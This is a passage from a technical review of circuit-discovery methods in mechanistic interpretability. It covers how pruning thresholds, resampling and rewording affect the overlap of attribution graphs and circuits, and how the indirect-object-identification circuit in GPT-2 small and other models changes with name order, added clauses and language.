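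B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, since every edge leads forward and paths therefore have a limited length. A node's influence on an output token is its entry in that token's row of B. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the method weights each token's row by its probability and adds the rows up.

Suppose the output gets 0.75 of its input from feature f and 0.25 from feature g, and f gets half of its own input from g. The influence of f is 0.75. The influence of g is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, although g's direct edge to the output is a third as strong as f's.

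The method then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until their combined share of the total influence reaches a node threshold. It recalculates A and the influences for the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying the edge's share of its target's input by the target's influence, then keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to an edge threshold. The defaults are 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, which typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths in a graph small enough to read.

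Influence is a reasonable basis for the ranking because, on 20 prompts, it predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's activity or its direct edge to the output did. But influence is relative, so a node's share can fall when another node contributes more, even if the first node's edges are unchanged.

### A node that vanishes at the cut-off

The following made-up example shows how this can affect a comparison. The same six nodes are active on two prompts, but their shares of the influence differ slightly.

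| Node | Share, prompt 1 | Running total | Share, prompt 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| d | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| e | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| f | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 80% keeps four nodes in the graph for prompt 1 and three in the graph for prompt 2. Node d drops out of the second graph although its share is 0.10 on both prompts. The only change is that c gained four percentage points from e and f, which neither graph includes. The Jaccard similarity of the nodes is 3/4 = 0.75, and d looks like a part of the mechanism that is active only on prompt 1. The weighted Jaccard similarity of the unpruned shares is 0.96/1.04 = 0.92.

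The edges can change more than the nodes. Losing node d removes every edge into or out of it, and the scores of the other edges change when the method recalculates A.

The example assumes that pruning keeps the item that brings the total to the threshold, as in the pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues for edges. For nodes, their pseudocode stops just before that item. Under the node rule, prompt 1 would keep a, b and c, while prompt 2 would keep only a and b, so c would be dropped from the prompt where its share is larger.

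*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. The graphs for text features were smaller than those for image features before pruning, but larger after pruning at the same 80% node threshold, with a median of 493 nodes against 310. Influence in the image stream is concentrated in a few strong features, so fewer are needed to reach 80%. If rewording a prompt spreads influence over more features, the pruned graph will grow for the same reason, and the maximum Jaccard similarity will fall.

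Pruning can also bias summary statistics because it thins layers unevenly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured the proportion of attribution-graph features that are close copies of single neurons in the model. As pruning became tighter, this proportion fell in early layers but stayed roughly flat in late layers.

An attribution graph depends on the pruning thresholds and on other settings of the tool that makes it. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for making these graphs. Its example code uses an edge threshold of 95%, but its command-line default is 98%, so two users could prune differently without choosing to. The graph covers only the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten tokens or 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. A rewording that makes the model less certain can therefore change which outputs the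 graph covers. By default, the graph also includes at most 7,500 features. Longer prompts have more active features, so a long version of a prompt may reach this limit when a short one doesn't.

### One graph pruned under many settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much the choice of thresholds matters. The method computes one attribution graph for a prompt and prunes it under B different settings, each a pair of node and edge thresholds. Every edge then gets a stability score:

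s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Edges that survive every setting (s(e) = 1) form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges "contingent" if they appear in at least half of the pruned graphs but not all, and treats the rest as noise.

The settings need to be chosen carefully, because looser ones add nothing to the consensus if each pruned graph lies inside the next. This happens if the first setting keeps 60% of node influence and 95% of edge influence, the second 80% and 98%, and the third 90% and 99%. Every edge in the smallest graph is then also in the other two, so the consensus is just the smallest graph. With three nested settings, the consensus equaled one of the pruned graphs on all 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and all 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

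Parekh avoids this by crossing the node and edge thresholds. A setting of 60% for nodes and 99% for edges keeps few nodes but nearly all the edges among them, whereas 90% and 95% keeps many nodes and fewer of their edges, so neither graph has to contain the other. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single pruned graph on only 8 of the 50 Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

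Under these nine settings, the mean Jaccard similarity between two pruned graphs of the same prompt was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. The model and the underlying attribution graph were also the same, so only the analyst's settings varied. Comparing two prompts across studies with different thresholds could therefore give a score this low even if the model processed both prompts identically. Parekh chose the settings to differ, so 0.33 overstates the effect of a small disagreement about thresholds. The figure also doesn't apply directly when both graphs have the same thresholds, though the problem with node d remains.

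In another analysis, with three settings, 2.5% of the edges (625) appeared in every pruned graph and 73% appeared in fewer than half. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because "fewer than half" of three graphs means one. According to an appendix, the same 625-edge core came from nested settings. If so, the 73% are the edges that only the loosest setting keeps. The figures imply about 25,000 edges in total, so the tightest and loosest graphs would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.025 even though the loosest contains every edge in the tightest.

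Parekh used activation patching on 20 prompts to test whether the edges that survive have a larger effect on the model's output. He copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits shifted toward that answer. The mean shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived in at least one setting. The consensus nodes thus produced 57% of the shift from that full set, and the random nodes 20%, so the consensus nodes have a large causal effect. The evidence is weaker for individual edges, because the rank correlation between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

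On short factual completions, the consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the nine pruned graphs, but kept 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. But on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, they kept no more of the weight than the same number of edges drawn at random from the union. A later abstract for *CIRCUS* adds 50 reasoning tasks and changes the summary figures to 28 times smaller and 86% of the influence.

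An edge with a stability score of 1 on one prompt survives every pruning threshold tried, but it could still be absent from another prompt's graph.

### Resampling and rewording a dataset

Circuits found with EAP-IG have another source of noise because the method averages edge scores over a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this noise in single edges and then in whole circuits. They first measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half its mean. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

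The first figure contains no approximation error, so its variation reflects real differences in how much edges matter on different prompts. A comparison between prompts should detect these differences, among other things. The extra variation under EAP suggests that its approximation adds noise.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the mean Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.561. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.799. Resampling changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, so the second figure alone does not show that paraphrasing changed a fifth of the mechanism.

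This doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling. The paraphrasing figure leaves out the subject-verb agreement task because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Drawing with replacement is also a fairly harsh test, since each new dataset contains only about 63% of the original examples, some of them repeated.

Small changes in method had even larger effects. On the task of completing a year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they averaged the scores and in what they patched in produced circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three. Both disagreed with the full model's answer on about 20% of the examples, so neither was clearly better. On IOI, two other versions produced circuits of six and nine edges that shared one edge, a similarity of 0.071. This is weaker evidence, because both circuits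 gave a different answer from the model on 69% of the examples, and two poor circuits would not be expected to share many edges.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own average of 0.561 is well below that threshold.

Some of this instability comes from the scoring formula, and a better one reduces it. EAP-IG weights the slopes equally at all its steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduce CEAP, which weights each slope by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, and the slopes are 1 and 5. EAP-IG gives (1 + 5)/2 = 3. CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4, which is closer to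 how much the output changed. The circuits CEAP found on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts each overlapped with one another at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

Wu and colleagues extracted a separate CEAP circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of differently worded templates. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost nothing. Extraction noise would have lowered the overlap within groups too, so it can't explain the difference between groups.

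Méloux and colleagues found circuits to be very stable under paraphrase, possibly because they compared averages over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared single prompts. If the original and paraphrased datasets contain a similar mix of templates, their averages can be nearly equal even when individual prompts use different edges. The studies also used different paraphrases, and subject-verb agreement, where the split was clear, is the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

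*Certified Circuits* repeats circuit discovery on many random subsets of the dataset and discards any component whose role changes between subsets. This provably keeps the selected circuit the same when up to a certain number of examples change. A new template that replaces most of the dataset would presumably exceed that number.

### Circuits for a single query

EAP-IG is less reliable on a single prompt because its errors aren't averaged out across many prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) limited circuits to 1,000 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small. A circuit extracted from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on that dataset, while circuits extracted from single prompts recovered less than 50% on average.

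As a remedy, they write nine paraphrases of a query, extract a circuit from each of the ten versions, run all ten circuits on the original query, and keep the one that best reproduces the model's behavior. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, this "best-of-N" procedure recovered about 60% of the behavior of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. A circuit extracted from the original query alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over all ten versions was no better than using the original query alone, possibly because averaging gives less weight to edges that matter only for the original wording.

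A circuit extracted from one wording often explains the model's behavior on a second wording better than the circuit extracted from that second wording does. Low overlap between the circuits for two paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that the model computes them differently, because at least part of the difference must come from noise in which edges ranked above the cut-off.

The circuits do share more edges than we would expect by chance. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the ten 500-edge circuits with one extracted from 1,000 prompts. All eleven shared 66 edges. Two random sets of 500 edges would share about eight, and eleven random sets would almost certainly share none. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one extracted from the original prompt. If we compared only that circuit with one of the others, these 23 edges would look like a difference between prompts.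 The "paraphrases" in this experiment were other IOI sentences chosen at random, so they varied in more than wording.

Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same query used for the final score will inflate that score somewhat, but a separate test suggests that the choice isn't just luck. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, removing gender-related features from the best circuit lowered the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. When comparing two prompts, though, best-of-N may select a different paraphrase for each, which adds another reason for their circuits to differ. It seems better to keep all ten circuits for each prompt and compare the two sets.

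Single prompts also cause trouble for the normalized faithfulness score, (c − b′)/(b − b′), because the model may score almost the same on the clean and corrupted versions of one prompt. The denominator is then close to zero. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, a circuit with 31 edges was 0.27 away from a perfect score of 1, and a larger circuit for the same prompt was about 80 away. If a researcher lets each circuit grow until it passes a faithfulness test, this instability ends up in the circuits' sizes and so in their overlap. Wu and Barez use a bounded score instead:

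NDF = 1 − min(|b − c| / |b − b′|, 1)

It is 1 when the circuit matches the model and 0 when the error is at least as large as the gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

### Pruning to a fixed number of features

A researcher can also keep a fixed number of features instead of a fixed share of the influence. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, developed a pruning method of this kind for cross-layer transcoders. For feature f at token position t, the score is

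S(f, t) = Σₛ (Δa · Wₛ) · ∇ₛL

where Δa is the difference in the feature's activity between the clean and corrupted prompts, Wₛ is the vector that the feature writes to place s in the model, and ∇ₛL is the slope of the task score there. The method keeps the K features with the largest absolute scores on each prompt. If one feature is active at two positions, it counts twice.

A fixed K would remove the artifact in the example above. The six nodes have the same order on both prompts, so any K from one to six gives identical graphs. Equal sizes also restore the maximum Jaccard similarity to 1. But if nodes d and e had shares of 0.10 and 0.09 on one prompt and the reverse on the other, a K of four would keep d in one graph and e in the other. A fixed K also hides any real difference in how many features the two prompts involve.

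Chen and colleagues look closely at features near the cut-off, because a feature that has little effect alone may matter in combination. They estimate the synergy of two features as the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects, and move features with high synergy up the ranking. In Llama-3.2-1B, this restored a feature that responds to words starting with "J", which had fallen just below the cut-off but reinforces a later feature that detects given names.

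On IOI in Llama, the correction brought the divergence from the model's output down from 1.33 to 1.22 at K = 50. By K = 200 it made no difference. Even with the correction, 50 features recovered only about 30% of the model's preference for the right name, so comparing such small graphs would leave out most of the behavior.

When Chen and colleagues replaced features one at a time, they often saw no effect, which they attributed to redundancy and compensation among the features. On average, only 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect. Redundant features are a likely cause of spurious differences between prompts, since a small change in scores may decide which of two near-duplicates enters the graph. Chen and colleagues tested how well the pruned features reproduce the output and how easy they are to interpret, but these tests don't measure whether the method selects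 the same features when the wording changes.

### Comparing prompts against a noise baseline

To tell a difference between prompts from noise, a researcher can measure how much graphs differ when the prompts are of the same kind.

Researchers should fix the thresholds (including τ for ACDC), the scoring method and the way of corrupting prompts before they look at the overlap. Otherwise it is too easy to choose settings that make two graphs look alike or different. Results at a few other thresholds, or with relevance patching in place of EAP-IG, are still worth reporting as a check.

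Next, the researcher repeats the extraction. For a circuit averaged over a dataset, this means drawing new samples of prompts from the same template. For a single prompt's attribution graph, it means changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing names with others of the same token length. Rerunning attribution on the identical prompt reveals little, because the procedure involves no random sampling and should return almost the same graph.

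Suppose there are ten graphs for each of two templates. They form 90 pairs within a template and 100 pairs between templates. The quantity of interest is

Δ = D_between − D_within

where each D is the mean Jaccard distance over those pairs. If D_between is 0.45 and D_within is 0.40, the templates differ hardly more than repeated draws from one template do. If D_within is 0.10, the same 0.45 is a large difference. A score between two single graphs can't distinguish these cases.

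An ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of Δ because the pairs share graphs and so aren't independent. A safer test shuffles the template labels among the 20 graphs many times and counts how often Δ is at least as large as the observed value. If some nodes still seem to belong to only one template, their shares in the unpruned graphs will show whether they are inactive on the other template or, like node d, fell just below the pruning threshold.

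Graphs from an unrelated task provide a second baseline. Wu and colleagues used this baseline to study models trained to have very few nonzero weights. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates of one coding task overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The sparser models may therefore have been reusing the same few parts for everything, rather than merging the templates' circuits into a single mechanism.

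## Indirect object identification under changed prompts

Researchers have studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small more closely than any other circuit. Nainani and colleagues found that the same 26 heads handle even sentences written to make those heads fail. Franco and colleagues found that swapping two names is enough to change the circuit. Both findings about reuse hold up fairly well, though they seem to conflict, because the first concerns which heads take part and the second concerns what those heads receive.

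### Sentences that should defeat the circuit

The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed requires the subject to be the only repeated name. In an early study of whether circuits generalize, Nainani and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that break this condition. DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" after the opening clause. TripleIO prompts mention it three times. If GPT-2 small dropped every repeated name, it would have no name left to output on either kind of prompt.

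They ran the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, ablating everything outside it, and then looked for the circuit the model uses on each kind. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Mentions of the indirect object | Faithfulness of the original circuit | Edges in the circuit for these prompts | Jaccard similarity to the original edges |
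|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1 | 0.895 | 110 | 1 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 1.285 | 120 | 0.92 |
| TripleIO | 3 | 2.586 | 130 | 0.85 |

The original circuit still worked, and on TripleIO it favored the correct name more than two and a half times as strongly as the whole model did. This stronger preference is good for solving the task, but it makes the circuit a worse explanation of the model, since a faithful circuit would be as uncertain as the model.

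Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 Hacking", after S2, the second mention of the subject. The original circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at that token. To run the circuit, researchers replace these heads' outputs at every other token, including the second "Mary", where the heads would otherwise detect that her name is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive information about only one repeated name, "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". So the ablation removes the difficulty the new prompts were meant to create. The high scores are not evidence of how the intact model, which can detect both repetitions, still ranks "Mary" above "John".

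The circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for the new prompts are better evidence. Both contain all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original circuit. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, and these additions are the only reason the Jaccard similarities fall below 1.

However, the search started from the original circuit, which made reuse easier to find. Tracing where the known heads get their input on the new prompts can reveal new edges, but it is likely to miss a separate route through other heads. The test could still have produced evidence against reuse, because some of the old heads might have had no effect on the new prompts. The result is therefore good evidence that the old heads still matter, but much weaker evidence that no other heads do. A search from scratch would have tested the second claim more fairly, although automated searches are noisy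 enough that it might have found spurious differences.

### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

The circuit can also go wrong on sentences from its own templates. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's, instead of averaging over all inputs. They paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts containing three different names, which gave a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the IOI prompt, replaced everything outside the circuit with its value on the corrupted prompt, and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the intact model's output.

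The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst pair contained the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2 small strongly favors "Tiffany", but the circuit's top answer was "them". In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives a drink to somebody, so "them" is a sensible answer there. The parts outside the circuit had evidently carried that answer over from the corrupted prompt.

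This pairing is harsh because it changes the place and the object as well as the names. When both prompts had the same place and object, as in the original dataset, the mean divergence fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for these matched prompts, the model's top answer is the correct name, while the circuit's is the subject's name.

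Eight of those ten sentences are about a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the dataset's eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active in romantic ones. They have not traced such a part, and the ablation itself may have supplied the wrong answer in three of the ten cases, where the corrupted prompt begins with the subject's own name.

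They also calculated that such a test needs 1,282 independent prompts for a 95% chance that the 96th percentile of the measured divergences is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. That measured percentile then gives a ceiling for the circuit's error on 95% of inputs drawn in the same way, but not for the worst 5% or for a template that was not in the sample.

Another kind of hard case is the roughly 1% of IOI prompts on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. A circuit that explains the model should make the same mistakes, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that the circuits it tested mostly don't. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the circuit of Wang and colleagues had a faithfulness of 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's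 errors. Circuits from three automated methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7%.

Every IOI circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced the model's errors less often than its correct answers, even when they compared errors with correct answers on which the model was equally undecided. Small inaccuracies in the circuit can tip a nearly undecided model, but they don't seem to fully explain the gap. The researchers then searched 3,574 possible additions to the circuit, each a head at a particular token position, and added 63. On 26,000 fresh prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of similar size did worse.

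So computation outside the 26-head circuit determines many of the model's errors, even on the original templates. This strengthens the doubt about the DoubleIO search, which could have missed similar contributions. In the two examples that Zhang and colleagues trace in detail, the added heads act through heads already in the circuit. In one, they change the queries of the S-inhibition and name-mover heads, and the model outputs "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In the other, they change the keys that the name movers match against. The same heads carry out the final steps whether the answer is right or wrong, but they receive different inputs.

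### How ACC++ traces a single prompt

To see such differences, a researcher needs a separate circuit for each prompt and a record of what passes along each edge. Franco and colleagues get both from ACC++. This method finds the earlier writes that cause a head to attend from one token to another, such as from the final "to" to "Mary".

The head's query and key matrices can be multiplied together into a single query-key matrix Ω. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for the attending token and one for the attended token. The attention score, before the head turns it into a weight, is then a sum with one term for every earlier component and every pair of directions:

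A′(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s = Σᵢ Σₖ (oᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here d is the attending token, s is the attended token, x_d and x_s are their residual streams, and oᵢ is component i's output at d. The vectors uₖ and vₖ are the kth pair of directions, and σₖ is the strength of that pair. A large term means that component i wrote along uₖ at the final "to" and that the residual stream at "Mary" has matching content along vₖ.

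Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs of directions. The layers below a head in layer 9 contain 117 heads and MLP blocks, and the token embedding brings the total to 118 components. That makes 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates for the attending token. The method treats the attended token the same way, using the directions vₖ.

ACC++ ranks the candidates by their contribution to the final attention weight, not the raw score. The difference matters because tokens compete for attention. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, and "Mary" has a score of 5 while the other two have scores of 2. "Mary" then gets a weight of 0.91. Candidate a contributes 2 to the score of "Mary" alone, candidate b contributes 1 to "Mary" alone, and candidate c contributes 2 to all three tokens. Removing c would not change the weight, although c adds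 as much to the score of "Mary" as a does. Removing a lowers the weight to 0.58, and removing b as well lowers it to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.4, the method would then stop and record a and b as edges.

The actual threshold is a constant divided by the number of tokens available to attend to. For IOI the constant is 2.5, so a head's attention weight must fall below 0.18 at the 14th token and below 0.15 at the 17th. Franco and colleagues chose the constant from the distribution of attention weights on each dataset, and acknowledge that they have no general rule for choosing it. A lower constant gives larger graphs, so comparisons between ACC++ graphs depend on a cut-off, as do comparisons between pruned attribution graphs.

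ACC++ builds a circuit by working backward from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. It finds the signals that caused each head to attend where it did, moves to the heads that wrote those signals, and repeats until there is no attention left to explain. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so two prompts could have the same ACC++ circuit even if an MLP block got its information from different places in each.

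The method also guarantees only that removing the signals would have lowered a head's attention, not that it would have changed the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately and found that removing the signals changed the model's IOI performance more than removing random signals did, even though the residual streams stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity near 0.99.

### Name order in one model, wording in another

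Researchers call the name order ABBA when the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John") and BABA when it comes second ("John and Mary … John"). Franco and colleagues traced every prompt that the model answered correctly in their IOI dataset, so their clusters leave out the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied.

They compared the circuits at three levels of detail: by component, by edge, and by combination of an edge and a direction. GPT-2 small has 658,944 such combinations. The templates separated better at each finer level. At the finest level, the prompt groupings differed across the three models they tested.

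| Model | Average circuit | Main grouping of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85 nodes, 154 edges | Two clean clusters, one for each name order |
| Pythia-160M | 76 nodes, 147 edges | Many small clusters that follow the wording |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87 nodes, 215 edges | A weak tendency to separate by name order, with several mixed clusters |

Extraction noise probably doesn't explain the split in GPT-2 small, since it would also separate prompts with the same name order. Misaligned tokens can't explain it either, because Franco and colleagues compare sets of edges without token positions. If anything, this hides some differences, since an edge used at one token in ABBA prompts and at another in BABA prompts counts as shared.

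The difference between clusters can be small, though. In Pythia-160M, sentences about two people "working at" a place and "commuting to" a place belong to different wording groups. Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit for each group and found that nearly all the signals match, usually in the same heads. One difference is that head 4.5 is active at an additional token in the "commuting to" sentence. That sentence contains the word "to" twice, and the head may help the model tell the second "to", which introduces the recipient, from the first. This looks more like the same procedure with a small extra step, as on the DoubleIO prompts, than a different way of solving IOI.

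The result for Gemma-2-2B is harder to interpret. Franco and colleagues think this model is sensitive to finer details of the prompt than name order or wording. When they compared two representative circuits for different wordings, the signals to head 5.0 were almost identical between the two, while those to heads 1.4 and 8.1 were nearly unrelated. The missing clusters could also mean that Gemma handles most prompts similarly and that the traces are noisier in a larger model. The distances between prompts with the same wording and name order would help decide between these explanations, because they should be small if the specific names and objects matter little.

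Averaging over both name orders in GPT-2 small therefore mixes two groups of circuits, but it is still normal practice. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, defines IOI as an equal mix of ABBA and BABA. Separating the two orders would fix the problem for GPT-2 small but not for Pythia-160M, where each wording would need its own average. Even on a task this simple, no list of prompt variations is safe to pool for every model.

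### One head with opposed signals

The split in GPT-2 small is clearest at name mover head 9.9, whose query receives partly opposed signals in the two name orders. Each order's representative circuit shows where those signals come from.

The representative BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends from there to "Kelly". In the ABBA prompt, Justin and Daniel are working at a house and Daniel gives somebody a snack. "Justin" is not the second item of a pair, so head 9.9 finds that name through more general cues, such as a signal for tokens that complete a sequence.

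Much is the same in both prompts. Five MLP blocks mark the indirect object as a proper noun, and head 9.9 uses this information in both. Head 5.9 receives almost identical signals in the two circuits. The signals into head 3.2 in the BABA circuit also closely match those into head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. A comparison by head would count heads 3.2 and 4.7 as a difference and head 9.9 as a match, although the signals suggest the opposite.

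A single mechanism could produce the opposed signals. The S-inhibition heads pass on a position that differs between the two name orders. If GPT-2 small represented "first" and "second" as opposite ends of one direction, swapping the names would reverse the signal to head 9.9. The same procedure would then handle both orders, using a variable that takes two values.

The clusters suggest that the two orders differ by more than a change of sign. The sets used for clustering record which component writes along which direction, but not the sign of what it writes. If only the sign changed, the sets would be identical and the two orders would fall into one cluster. Since they separate cleanly, some of the components or directions must differ too. The signals on the attended side of head 9.9 fit this reading, because their cosine similarity is near zero, whereas a simple reversal should make it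 negative. This evidence is weaker, because each figure is a sum over many signals, and shared ones such as the proper-noun signal could cancel out a reversal. The signal comparison also uses only one representative prompt per order, while the clusters are based on thousands. A transfer test would be needed to find out whether the two sets of signals are interchangeable.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They trained sparse autoencoders and transcoders on GPT-2 small and traced which features led to "Mary" in the standard sentence and in the version that begins "When John and Mary". Their search runs backward from the output and discards weak features as it goes, so earlier features get no credit for acting through discarded ones. The important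 heads were the same for both sentences and agreed with those of Wang and colleagues.

Those heads used different features depending on the order of the names. When "Mary" comes second, it activates a "consecutive entity" feature, which marks the name after an "and". The second "John" activates a feature indicating that "and" followed the first "John". At the final "to", another feature combines this information into a search for the name after "and", and the name movers find "Mary". When "Mary" comes first, it instead activates a "centered entity" feature, which marks an important name at its first appearance, and the final token searches for that feature.

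Ge and colleagues list several features in their appendix that play the same role in both circuits, including those that simply identify "John", "and" and "Mary", although they write that the circuits consist of "completely different" features. The circuits differ in the later steps that select a name. Ge and colleagues studied only two prompts and warn that the analysis might not generalize. Still, the two studies support each other. One split activations into learned features, and the other split attention by the model's own weights. Both found that GPT-2 small treats a name after "and" as half of a pair and a name before it as something more general.

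A plausible reason for this asymmetry is that GPT-2 small processes text from left to right. It has not reached the "and" when it processes the first name, so nothing it computes at that token can mark the name as part of a pair, whereas at the second name it can. But this can't be a complete explanation, because Pythia-160M processes text from left to right too, and its circuits show little sign of a consistent split by name order. Left-to-right processing makes it easy for a model to treat the two orders differently, and GPT-2 small apparently learned to do so.

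### The same task in four languages

Translation changes a prompt much more than swapping two names does. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders in each language. They traced the prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model, and in Gemma-2-2B. Largely the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages.

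The signals again showed differences that the list of components did not. In mGPT, the prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. A Spanish sentence with the indirect object first was generally closer to a French sentence with the same order than to a Spanish sentence with the opposite order. Within each order, the languages formed separate groups, although Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, the prompts grouped by language and not by name order, which fits that model's weak response to name order in English.

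Franco and colleagues then asked whether circuits differ more between languages that are less alike. For each pair of languages, they matched prompts with the same wording and name order and averaged the Jaccard distances between their circuits. They compared these averages with distances from URIEL+, a database of linguistic features. In mGPT, the averages had a correlation of 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with distance in ancestry. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

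These correlations are high, but four languages make only six pairs. With six independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and these points are not independent, because each language appears in three of them. The three languages other than English are all Romance languages, so half the pairs compare English with a Romance language, and a single difference between English and the other three could produce most of the correlation. For Gemma, none of the database's four other kinds of distance, such as geographic distance, correlated significantly with the circuits. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

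Some of the differences between languages may also come from wording. The Spanish prompts contain "le", a pronoun that marks an indirect object before the noun itself appears, and the English prompts have no equivalent. In Pythia-160M, differences between English wordings were enough to produce separate clusters. The language groups in mGPT could therefore reflect small grammatical words as much as any deeper difference in how the model handles each language. Testing more wordings in each language would help separate these explanations.

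### Why both findings can be true

The DoubleIO study counted heads and edges, so it could detect a new head or connection but not a change in what passed along an existing connection. Franco and colleagues also counted directions, and found that the templates separated less clearly by components alone. So the studies don't disagree about which heads GPT-2 small uses for IOI. The same name movers and S-inhibition heads appear with added clauses and with either name order, but the signals that reach them change with name order.

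The two findings support different predictions. If head 9.9 copies the answer in both name orders, removing it should directly weaken the right answer in both, although backup heads may offset some of the effect. Removing the signal that marks the second item of a pair should mainly impair performance on BABA prompts. A developer who had tested only BABA prompts would have reason to expect the same head to do the copying on ABBA prompts, but little reason to expect the same mistakes. In the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, the name movers worked as usual, but their inputs led them to the wrong name.

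## Attribution graphs for factual recall and other tasks under rewording

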